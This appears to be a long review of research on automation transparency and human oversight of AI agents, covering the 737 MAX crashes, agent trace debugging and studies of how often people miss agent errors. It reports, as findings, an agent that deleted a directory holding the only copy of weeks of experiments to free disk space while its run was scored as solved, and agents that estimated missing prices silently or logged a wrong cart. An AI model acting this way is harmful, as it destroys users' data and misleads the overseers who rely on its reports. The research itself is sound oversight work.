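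Tests of the model's predictions gave inconsistent results. Performance did not always improve from level to level, and effects on workload were mostly weak. Few studies had measured situation awareness, the outcome the model is named after, and the benefits they found were small. In Boyce and colleagues' own experiment, 45 students monitored a simulated vehicle with one, two or all three levels of information, and situation awareness did not differ significantly between groups. Trust rose during the experiment only in the group with two levels.

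Skraaning and Jamieson ran the nuclear experiments, which perhaps made them readier than most to doubt the model, but Bhaskara's earlier review of five studies supports some of their doubts. Information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some studies adding more information made it worse. In the one study that measured situation awareness, showing reasoning and predicted outcomes improved it, but the benefit disappeared when the display also included uncertainty. The navigator experiment later found clearer benefits, but its designers worked from a model of how people process information, so it supports transparency more than this particular model.

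Many "transparent" displays show the task as well as the agent's reasoning. For the second level, Boyce and colleagues marked the areas that would endanger the vehicle or help it. These markings explain the vehicle's choice of route, but a soldier could also use them as a map of hazards without any interest in the vehicle's reasoning. The graphs in the 2024 experiment likewise gathered conditions that were scattered across a map. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from presenting the task better, which is what an ecological display does.

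An experiment with a refund agent could compare showing operators evidence with showing them the agent's explanation. One group of operators would see the warehouse's record of each return, and another would see the agent's statement that the customer had returned the item. If the first group caught more errors, the agent's explanation would have been a poor substitute for the evidence.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and electronic stability control

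Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when designers hide automation that people may have to override. Daniels (2020), in *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*, gives the death tolls as 189 in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019, a total of 346. (Skraaning and colleagues' figure of 364 is a misprint.)

As they explain, Boeing wanted to put larger, more efficient engines on a 1960s design. The engines did not fit under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply during takeoff and risk a stall. To make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

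Boeing assumed that MCAS would never need a pilot's attention. Neither the flight manual nor the training for pilots moving to the new model mentioned it. In both 737 MAX 8 accidents, a faulty sensor reported too steep an angle and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. The pilots could counter it by adjusting the stabilizer themselves, but they could not see what the system was doing. Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe (2022), in *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, call the case a catastrophic failure of transparency.

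The pilots needed to know that an automatic system was moving the stabilizer, which sensor reading had triggered it and how to stop it. They did not need a full account of how MCAS worked. Boeing had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but it might not have helped. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes the automation as having worked as designed until bad data made it uncontrollable. A light that detected only faults within MCAS could have stayed off while MCAS responded correctly to a false reading.

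The accidents are therefore strong evidence for showing operators an automatic system's actions and inputs, and weaker evidence for showing them its reasoning. The accidents also had other causes. Skraaning and colleagues mention poor sensor maintenance and a cockpit that may have overloaded the pilots. They leave open whether a hidden MCAS would have been safe if it had compared several sensors.

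Electronic stability control is an example of automation that designers can reasonably hide. When a car loses traction, the system compensates without involving the driver, and it saves thousands of lives a year. A skidding driver has no time to read about the correction and could not make a better one by hand. MCAS, the automated flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, seemed similar to its designers, but the pilots were its only protection against a bad sensor. If a design relies on a person to correct the automation, that person has to be able to see what the automation is doing.

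### When transparency is likely to help with AI agents

Skraaning and colleagues ask, but do not answer, which general features of a system should lead designers to expose or hide its workings. The evidence suggests several such features, and AI agents built on language models have only some of them.

Transparency is most useful when a person may have to step in and can do something the automation cannot. Agents meet this condition because they misread instructions and act on outdated records, and companies rely on operators to notice. Hiding an agent's actions from operators would therefore repeat Boeing's mistake.

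The operator also needs time to read the agent's reasoning. If an agent waits for approval before making a $50,000 payment, the operator has that time, and a few more seconds of delay would do little harm. The refund agent makes 230 payments an hour, which leaves the operator under 16 seconds for each one, too little to follow the reasoning behind them all.

Skraaning and Jamieson's successful displays described automation that did one small job, and appeared beside the component involved. Many agent interfaces are closer to the displays in the third experiment. They list what the agent has done, is doing and plans to do in a panel separate from the orders or accounts it is changing. Operators may also be new to the agent, as the crews were to the automation in 2009. Designers therefore have good reason to expect the same competition for attention, although an agent differs from a nuclear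 plant's start-up program and experiments with agents' traces provide more direct evidence.

The automation's workings should also be simple enough to describe briefly and accurately. An interlock follows a fixed rule, and the aid in the 2024 experiment added up scores that a graph could reproduce exactly. A language model has no such rule to display, and the reasoning it writes may differ from the process that produced its action. For such opaque systems, Skraaning and colleagues propose "attainable comprehension", in which operators get a simplified rationale. Computer scientists first developed many such explanation methods for developers. Skraaning and colleagues want the rationale to help operators justify the system's decisions and trust those decisions. Given the experiments on advice, that seems the wrong goal for an operator whose job is to catch errors. The rationale should make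 wrong decisions easier to recognize, even if it makes the operator trust the agent less.

For most operators, the display should show what the agent is about to do and the evidence it is using, next to the record it will change. For a refund, it could show "paying $80 on order 2041" beside the warehouse's entry for the return and any earlier payment on the order. These facts come mostly from the first level of the transparency model and from the work itself. The operator can compare them without having to judge whether the agent's explanation sounds convincing.

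The agent's longer reasoning could be available on request, but this may not make operators more accurate. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that people who could choose how much information to see were no more accurate than people with a fixed display. The display could instead choose what to show. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* (Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues) reviewed 14 studies and found that researchers were moving away from constant high transparency toward displays that adapt to the situation. For the refund agent, an adaptive display might add the reasoning only when a payment doesn't match the records. By then the operator has a specific question, such as why the same order is getting a second $80 payment. If the agent noted that the customer returned two identical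 lamps, the operator could check that with the warehouse.

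## What developers need to debug an agent

An operator can often manage with a few facts from an agent's trace, but a developer who has to find out why the agent failed and fix it may need the whole trace and the records of many other runs. Agents are harder to debug than most software because the same request can lead to different behavior each time, and the fault may be in a badly worded instruction instead of the code.

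Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied a failure that illustrates the process. A team of five agents had to find out how many at bats (official turns at batting) the New York Yankee with the most walks had in the 1977 baseball season. The Orchestrator agent planned the work and gave instructions, and the Web Surfer agent looked things up in a browser. After 71 messages, the team gave a wrong answer instead of the correct one, 519.

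| Step | In the baseball example | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | The answer is not 519 | The expected result, and a list of what the agents changed |
| Reproduce it | Ask again and see whether the answer is still wrong | The exact request, and the versions of the models, instructions and tools |
| Find the first step that went wrong | The Web Surfer misreads a table of statistics | The full input, output, tool results and timing of each step |
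| Form a hypothesis | The Orchestrator's instruction was too vague | The instruction as the Web Surfer received it |
| Change one thing | Tell the Web Surfer to sort the table by walks first | A saved state from just before that step |
| Rerun | See whether the answer is now 519, more than once | The old and new runs side by side |
| Check for regressions, or new faults that the repair causes | Try many other questions | Results for each question before and after the change |

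Developers usually go around this cycle several times, because a repair that doesn't work gives them a better idea of the fault.

### Noticing and reproducing a failure

Checking an agent's result against a known answer catches wrong answers, but it can miss damage the agent did on the way to a right one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In one, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. It finished the project and the test scored the run as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run.

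Some failures are hard to reproduce. If a fault appears in one run out of five, a developer has to run the task 14 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. After an attempted repair, 14 successful runs in a row would still happen about 4% of the time even if the repair did nothing.

If each run takes 40 minutes, 14 runs take more than nine hours. Restarting from a state saved five minutes before the fault would cut this to 70 minutes. But it could mislead the developer if the real cause came before the saved state, because every rerun would inherit it.

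### How a trace is built from timed records

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It builds a trace from spans, each of which records one operation with a name, a start time, an end time and further details called attributes. One span can contain others. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* supplies common names for what agents do, such as `invoke_agent` for running an agent and `execute_tool` for using a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers single calls to a model. Part of the baseball run might look like this, with invented times:

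| Span | Contained in | Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` Orchestrator | – | 0–42 | The whole run |
| `chat` | Orchestrator | 0–4 | The model wrote a plan |
| `invoke_agent` Web Surfer | Orchestrator | 4–38 | The Web Surfer looked for the player |
| `chat` | Web Surfer | 4–6 | The model chose a page |
| `execute_tool` open page | Web Surfer | 6–13 | The browser returned a table of statistics |
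| `chat` | Web Surfer | 13–38 | The model misread the table |
| `chat` | Orchestrator | 38–42 | The model wrote the final answer |

The developer can use the nesting to see which agent requested each operation, and the times to find delays, such as the slow responses that led to the refund agent's duplicate payments.

The attributes help the developer reproduce a run. They include the agent's version, the settings that control randomness, and both the model requested and the model that produced the response. These can differ. For example, a request for "gpt-4" may be handled by the dated version "gpt-4-0613". The attributes can also include a seed, a number that makes a repeat run more likely, but not certain, to give the same result.

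However, software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions doesn't record the messages sent to the model or its standing instructions unless somebody turns this on. This default is reasonable because messages can contain customers' private data and take up a lot of storage. But without the messages, the developer in the baseball example would know that the Web Surfer's model took 25 seconds to answer, but not what the Orchestrator had told the Web Surfer to do.

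The conventions are also unfinished. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still with the status "Development", and had not officially released them from there by August 21. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now only directs readers to the new location. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the attribute that identifies the model's provider. A developer who compares this month's runs with last year's may therefore have to look for the provider under two names.

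### Finding the first step that went wrong

Finding the error takes people a long time. In the first part of Epperson and colleagues' study, six people with computer science backgrounds had 15 minutes for each failed run and spent about ten of them reading before they tried a change.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could do this work, which they call failure attribution. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and three experts identified the agent and the step responsible for each. The labeling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

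The experts were looking for the decisive error. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake in a run *r* is decisive if

*Z*(*r*) = 1 and *Z*(*r*′) = 0,

where *r*′ is the run as it would have gone if the agent had acted correctly at that step and the later steps had followed from that. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

Of the three methods tested, asking a model to read the whole log at once was best at finding the agent responsible for a failure, naming the right one in 53.5% of cases. Going through the log one step at a time was best at finding the step responsible, but it was right in only 14.2% of cases, and its accuracy fell close to zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. Across the logs of one five-agent system, though, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, which could help a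 developer decide where to start even if many of the individual diagnoses are wrong.

Researchers have since used other definitions of the step to blame. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blames a checker that misses an error it was supposed to catch. If the Web Surfer misread a number at step 20 and a checking agent approved it at step 30, Zhang and colleagues would blame step 20 and Chen and colleagues would blame step 30. A developer might want to fix both. Rahman and colleagues judge each step on the evidence the agent had at the time, so an agent is not at fault for trusting a page that later proves wrong. Because the definitions differ, accuracy figures from these studies are not directly comparable.

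Results from late 2026 are better but still poor. *DeFA* (2026) reports that the step-by-step method, with three models on Zhang and colleagues' failure logs, found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases. It came within three steps in about 60%, which is a loose standard because most of the logs have at most ten steps. On the longer runs that Rahman and colleagues collected, the best of six leading models found the first mistake in 27% of software engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs.

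Larger models may not solve the problem by themselves. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent improvement with size, though one of its comparisons involved only models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and that comparison is weak evidence about the largest models. Rahman and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on runs with each step labeled right or wrong, and it located mistakes better than all six of the much larger models.

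The labels take a lot of work to produce. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) criticizes existing methods for needing either such labels or a great deal of computation. One way to get labels with less work is to insert an error into a successful run and keep the result if the run then fails. *ReCast* (2026) describes a collection of 12,326 failures made this way. The exact location of each error is known, but inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make by themselves. Methods such as *RecordRoute* (2026) are now designed to identify the kind of error as well as the agent and the step.

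Rahman and colleagues found that invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but that most of them followed from an earlier error in reasoning or planning. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. The first error message in a trace may therefore come well after the mistake that caused it, which may make it a poor place for a developer to start reading.

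### What the trace has to include

Developers often cannot tell from an agent's output alone whether it misread a good instruction or followed a bad one. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of the failures in Zhang and colleagues' logs, because those logs contain only what the agents wrote. Chen and colleagues also collected 220 failures with full traces and gave them to an automated debugging agent. It found the decisive step in 30% of cases with the full trace, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% when the system's configuration and design were also missing.

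Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, studied the same problem with artificial faults. In their workflows, a series of components had to update one record, such as an order. The researchers made one component choose a reference to the wrong record, which had no visible effect at first. Later, another component looked up the reference and updated the wrong record without raising an error. A final check found the mismatch. Five AI models read the traces and tried to detect the faults and identify where each began.

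With full traces, the models detected almost every fault and located between 34% and 97% of the origins. Zhu and Pu then reduced the traces to the fields they could match to OpenTelemetry's generic conventions. The models still detected almost every fault, but none located more than 0.5% of the origins. A company that opts in to recording messages would have more information than this reduced trace contains.

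When the researchers removed only the component's choice of reference from the traces, the models located no origins. This is partly because the experiment paired each faulty run with another that had the same symptoms but a different origin. Without that choice, the two traces were identical, so a model that gave the same answer for both could be right about at most one. But the models also did badly on Chen and colleagues' failures, which nobody had planted, locating 10% to 24% of the decisive steps with the content of the messages and none without it.

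A developer also needs to know when a trace has too little evidence to show where a failure began. Zhu and Pu gave the models some traces that fitted two possible origins equally well, and told them to say so if the evidence was insufficient. With the most detailed of these traces, Claude Opus 5 wrongly named a single origin 12.5% of the time, and two other models did so every time. A developer who believed such an answer could spend a day repairing a component that worked.

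### Testing a repair by rewinding the agent

Epperson and colleagues interviewed five experienced developers, and four of them complained that testing changes to an agent was slow because they had to restart the run each time. If the fault came late in the run, they waited a long time to see whether the change had worked. Epperson and colleagues therefore built AGDebugger, a tool that saves each agent's state before every message. A developer can go back to any message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. The tool keeps the old run and displays the new one beside it, with the messages from before the edit in a fainter color.

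This lets a developer test a hypothesis. In the baseball run, the Orchestrator had asked the Web Surfer to identify the player with the most walks and give his at bats. One participant rewrote the request, telling the Web Surfer to sort the table by walks and report the at bats in the first row. If the answer is then correct, the developer has evidence that vague instructions caused the failure, and can make the Orchestrator's own instructions more specific.

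In the second part of the study, eight people had 30 minutes to steer a failed run to the right answer. They made 24 edits, 14 of which added more specific instructions. Only two people succeeded, both by editing early messages. Epperson and colleagues suggest that later edits had less effect because everything earlier in the conversation still influenced the model. Participants were often unsure whether an edit had any effect, since the model might have behaved differently without it.

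The participants liked the tool and rated rewinding 4.9 out of 5, but it is less clear that the tool made them better at debugging. In the first part of the study, participants described errors just as well with a reduced version that couldn't rewind, though five of the six preferred the full one. The second part had no comparison group. All 14 participants worked at one company on the same two tasks, so the study is better evidence about how developers work than about how much the tool helps.

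Rewinding also has technical limits. AGDebugger restores the web page the Web Surfer was viewing and its position on the page, but not the website's full state, and it cannot unsend an email. Developers can avoid this problem by testing with simulated services, such as a mail server that delivers nothing.

Automated tools can also rewind a system and rerun it. When Chen and colleagues let their debugging agent do this from suspect steps, its accuracy rose from 30% to 33%, which means it got about seven more of the 220 failures right.

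A repair that works on one task may cause failures on others. Suppose an agent passes 140 of 200 test tasks before a repair and 143 after it. It may now pass 12 tasks it used to fail and fail nine it used to pass. The developer can see this only by comparing the results task by task, and then has to rerun the nine several times, because some may have failed by chance.

### Explanation methods made for developers

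Skraaning and colleagues describe two main approaches among the methods that computer scientists first developed to explain AI models to developers. One is to build a model simple enough for people to understand. The other is to explain a complicated model afterwards, for example by approximating it with a simpler one or by measuring how much each input affects the output.

Explanations of which inputs a model relies on are useful to people who can change the model. Suppose a company uses a model to send customers' messages to the right department, and an explanation shows that the model relies heavily on the sender's email address. A developer can remove the address and retrain the model, but an employee with one misdirected message can only forward it, and doesn't need the explanation to do so.

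Researchers later turned to end users. The US defense research agency DARPA, for instance, funded a program to help end users understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems. Skraaning and colleagues describe two separate needs in nuclear plants. Operators need to understand and predict what automation does, while plant owners and regulators need to trace how and why it failed. A method for tracing failures may be too slow or too detailed for operators.

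### What an operator with two minutes could use

The full trace would slow an operator down most. The messages in the baseball run totaled 6,368 words, which would take about 27 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. An operator with two minutes would read less than a tenth of them. The full input to each model call would take even longer to read, because it repeats much of the earlier conversation.

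A model's guess about which step went wrong first could also waste the operator's time, since the best leading models were right in less than a third of long runs. Even a correct guess would mainly explain what had already happened. Seeds and token counts are quick to read but would rarely affect the operator's decision to step in.

Other records would be useful to an operator in a shorter form. A list of what the agent has changed or is about to change would have helped in the disk space example, where the operator needed to know that the directory had no other copy. Version numbers can help if faults begin just after an update, because the operator may be able to switch back to the previous version without knowing what is wrong with the new one. A comparison with other runs could be a single line, such as "40 searches so far; similar tasks usually take 10."

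Saved states could let the operator return the agent to a point before its mistake and correct the instruction. The display would also have to list any later actions that rewinding would not undo, such as sending an email or making a payment, because the agent might otherwise repeat them.

Zhu and Pu's results suggest that an operator needs much less information to notice a failure than a developer needs to find its cause. But their workflows ended with a check that compared the updated record with the correct one, so an operator who relied on it would find out only after the agent had changed the wrong record. To prevent the error, the software would have to compare the agent's chosen record with the requested one before the update and alert the operator if they did not match.

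## How well people find errors from an agent's trace

When no automatic check catches a mistake, someone has to find it by reading the agent's trace. Researchers have begun to measure how well people do this, and in the experiments that counted missed errors, people missed about a third to three fifths of the wrong results they checked. Better displays have mostly made people faster, with little evidence that they help people catch more errors.

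### What people miss in an ordinary trace

Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. The agent worked in a web browser through an interface called Magentic-UI. The agent's trace lists its plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, with screenshots alongside.

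In the first study, people could edit the plan or take over the browser while the agent was running, and the agent needed their approval for actions it could not undo. Each person ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

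The mistakes were small. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

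In another task, the agent had to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe website. Five of the ten attempts were wrong, usually because the agent did not scroll down to a section whose heading was already visible. The third task was to put a pizza in a shopping cart. Only one of the nine attempts failed, and in that attempt the log was wrong about what the cart contained.

The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the trace contributed to the failures, though participants' comments suggest that it was at least partly responsible. They found the trace wordy and repetitive, and many looked only at the final answer unless something in it seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust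 the agent anyway. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise described skipping an agent's reasoning or giving up on it. Opening the trace only when the answer looks odd works for large errors but can miss small ones, such as an estimated ticket price that is a few dollars off.

### Three ways to shorten a trace

In the second study, people judged runs that had already finished. They saw the task, the agent's answer and one of three summaries, with the full trace beside it. The first summary was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a short written justification with phrases that linked to screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark for each one met, followed by the agent's assumptions.

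| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the list of requirements, but this is only weak evidence that the list is the best display. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the tasks with the list may have been easier. Only six judgments separate it from the flowchart. People also spent longer with the list and went back to the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some found it hard to follow what the agent had done from the list alone.

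With the other two summaries, people judged the answers less accurately than they would have by rejecting every one without looking. They were right 57% of the time with the flowchart and 63% with the citations. Rejecting everything would have been right 66% of the time, because about two thirds of the answers were wrong. Doing so would be useless in practice because it discards the correct answers too, but the comparison shows how strongly people leaned toward accepting what they saw.

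### Why a reasonable process misleads

People who accepted a wrong answer in the second study often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." Accepting a wrong answer because the steps seem reasonable is overreliance, which is closely related to automation bias.

The aquarium task shows what is wrong with this reasoning. A sensible plan is to find the ticket and pass prices, multiply the ticket prices by four visits, and subtract. An agent can follow this plan whether it uses the real youth price or makes one up. Flowcharts of the two runs could look the same, because they show only the order of the steps and the error is inside a step.

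A reasonable process is therefore evidence of a right answer only to the extent that wrong runs look unreasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of right runs and 85% of wrong ones. The chance that an answer with a reasonable-looking process is right is

0.70 × 0.95 / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85) ≈ 0.72.

Reading the process has raised the operator's justified confidence from 70% to 72%. The operator could instead compare the prices with the aquarium's website. If the prices matched in 95% of correct runs but only 10% of wrong ones, a match would raise that confidence from 70% to 96%.

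A larger experiment found the same tendency with plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan for each task before carrying it out. One task required two currency trades, but the agent's plan put both into a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a trade unless someone split the step. Among people who could not edit the plan, 80% to 89% trusted it to produce the correct result.

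He and colleagues also report how often people's trust was "calibrated", meaning they trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. Depending on the task and the group, the rate was 75% to 97% for good plans but 3% to 27% for flawed ones. The range for flawed plans exaggerates the problem, because the measure counts trust in a flawed plan as a mistake even when the plan works. One flawed plan, for paying a credit card bill, led to the correct result in 78% of fully automatic runs. The currency plan never worked, so it is better evidence, although people could spot its flaw only if they remembered a rule from the tutorial.

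Evidence can mislead people, as a plan can. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's second study accepted a wrong answer because it came with supporting screenshots, and some had not looked at every screenshot. In the third study, people often checked the arithmetic, where mistakes are easy to see, and missed an error in another part of the task.

With software, the misleading evidence can be a passed test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the researchers arranged for the code to contain a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, they could read, test and edit it or ask the agent to change it.

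Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. When a defect made the checks fail and a comment described the problem, participants readily identified the faulty code.

Dissanayake and colleagues report that people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Repairing a defect also takes time, so the difference doesn't show that people would have found the remaining defects with five more minutes of reading.

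### Requirements, assumptions and missing information

A flowchart shows only what the agent did, so it omits steps the agent skipped and facts it failed to find. A list of requirements is based on the task, so it can show these gaps. If the task calls for a youth price and the agent never found one, the list still has a line for it, which can be marked "not found, estimated." A participant in the second study ranked the list first for this reason and thought the other two summaries suggested unjustified confidence.

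Assumptions are useful because people cannot specify everything in advance. Someone who asks about aquarium passes may not know that residents pay a different price until the agent reaches the page with that option. Asking the person about every such choice would soon take more of their time than doing the task themselves. Listing the choice as "assumes you are not a Washington resident" takes one line and reminds the reader that there was another option. One participant complained that citations, by contrast, direct the reader to the sources the agent used and not to those it never opened.

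*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from users' accounts of failures. It argues that displays should follow the user's "mandate", their expectations for how the agent should do the task. Without such a display, users have to either rely on the agent's report, which may be inaccurate, or inspect the trace themselves.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added requirements and assumptions to the interface for their third study. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if the agent had not found enough information. Selecting a line took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the runs had wrong answers, and participants had about five minutes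 per run.

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or by two correct judgments out of 48. The published averages make it possible to work out where those two came from:

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers missed | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
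| Confidence when people accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People missed just as many errors with the new interface. The whole gain came from accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected. Adding transparency produced the same pattern in the experiments on automated advice.

The time saved may be due to chance, because the researchers' 95% confidence interval for it includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. If that rise is real, it does more harm than the averages suggest. With the ordinary trace, people were less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so a company could have sent answers accepted with low confidence to a second person. With the new interface the difference disappeared, so confidence would no longer help the company choose which answers to recheck.

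The researchers suspect that the green check marks were partly responsible. They had prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met in the trace still got a check mark. One participant said the system seemed completely confident. Another concluded that the answer was correct because the requirements and assumptions made sense, which is the same mistake described earlier of trusting an answer because the process seemed reasonable.

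A list of requirements can catch an error only if something other than the agent supplies the evidence. The refund balance has the same weakness when an agent both approves and pays the refunds. In the aquarium example, the line about the youth price should show the price next to the part of the web page it came from, and should have no check mark if no such page exists. This is a reasonable inference from the study, but the researchers did not test such a display.

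The experiment may also have underestimated the benefit of the new interface. Participants could use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which would have narrowed the difference between the two conditions. Several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life, so the interface might matter more there.

### Finding a fact and noticing an error

Two other displays helped people work with finished runs faster. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs of web agents and found that, on average, only about three of the 12 steps in a run contained anything needed to verify the answer. The rest were page loading, scrolling, dead ends and failed attempts. The paper's tool, also called HANSEL, picks out the relevant web pages and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place, so a person can see, for example, that the agent searched in the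 wrong city.

Fourteen people tried HANSEL on finished runs and worked faster with it. Their accuracy rose from 75% to 82% overall and from 61% to 68% on wrong answers, but with so few people, differences this small could easily arise by chance. The tool selects pages automatically, and in a separate test it found 86% of the pages that human readers had marked as evidence. A person who relies on its selection would therefore sometimes lack a page they need, and might not know it.

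*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer improvement on an easier task. Eight people answered questions about finished traces, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. With the AgentGUI interface, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. The interface also lets a person redirect an agent during a run, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this with people.

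AgentGUI's participants knew from the questions what to look for, and they did not have to judge whether the agent was right. In the aquarium study, the difficulty was in thinking to ask where the youth price came from. Anyone who was asked could probably have found out. A designer could put such questions on the display for each type of task, since good interfaces seem to help people answer them.

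### Intervening while the agent works

Most of this evidence comes from people who reviewed finished work. It applies directly to an operator who approves a report before it goes out, but less well to one who watches an agent and may have to stop it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers oversee agents before, during and after a run. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) argues that checking finished output is not enough and that designers should build checks into the run. This seems right for irreversible actions, but the few experiments on live intervention do not show that people catch errors more reliably that way.

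In the most direct test of how well people find errors from an agent's trace, He and colleagues had some participants approve the agent's plan and actions automatically. Others could edit the plan, others could approve or change each action before the agent took it, and the rest could do both.

| What people could do | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fully automatic) | 54% |
| Approve or change each action | 53% |
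| Edit the plan | 47% |
| Both | 56% |

The averages combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. On one task, the agent had to plan a trip to Japan and often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Having people approve each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but most people still accepted the wrong trip. On another, the agent's plan for setting an alarm was already correct, and letting people edit it lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%. An operator display with an edit button therefore needs a way to undo edits, which some participants asked for.

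Taking part also made people less confident in the plan and its execution, but no better at judging whether the result was correct. Grunde-McLaughlin's new interface instead made people more confident, but their ability to recognize an error again stayed about the same.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied oversight on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with a pre-checked box for sharing personal data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on eight others. They watched a recording of the agent and could pause or skip the recording to signal disagreement, so the intervention was only simulated.

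On ten of the 16 websites, people avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone. They avoided it equally often on four and less often on two. (The text of the paper gives 14 improvements, apparently counting the ties.) The agent's own behavior probably explains much of the improvement. In earlier tests without an overseer, it had avoided the manipulation on 11 of the websites and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. With people overseeing, the avoidance rate was at least 91% on those 11, but between 25% and 82% on the five where the agent had asked. The agent's requests may still have helped, since people working alone did worse on four of those five. Each of these percentages comes from only about 11 people.

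Tang and colleagues also describe how overseeing an agent narrowed people's attention. Participants looked at the product the agent had selected and overlooked the others on the page, or inspected only the browser tab it had opened. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and some missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and one supposed it had picked the cheapest product. Like the nuclear crews whose displays described the agent instead of the plant, these people were busy working out what the agent was doing and had less attention left for the website.

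The people who did well often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This crude rule helped them avoid some manipulations they had not recognized. Stopping does little harm when the task is to buy trash bags, but an operator who stopped a refund agent at every surprise would soon have many customers waiting for refunds.

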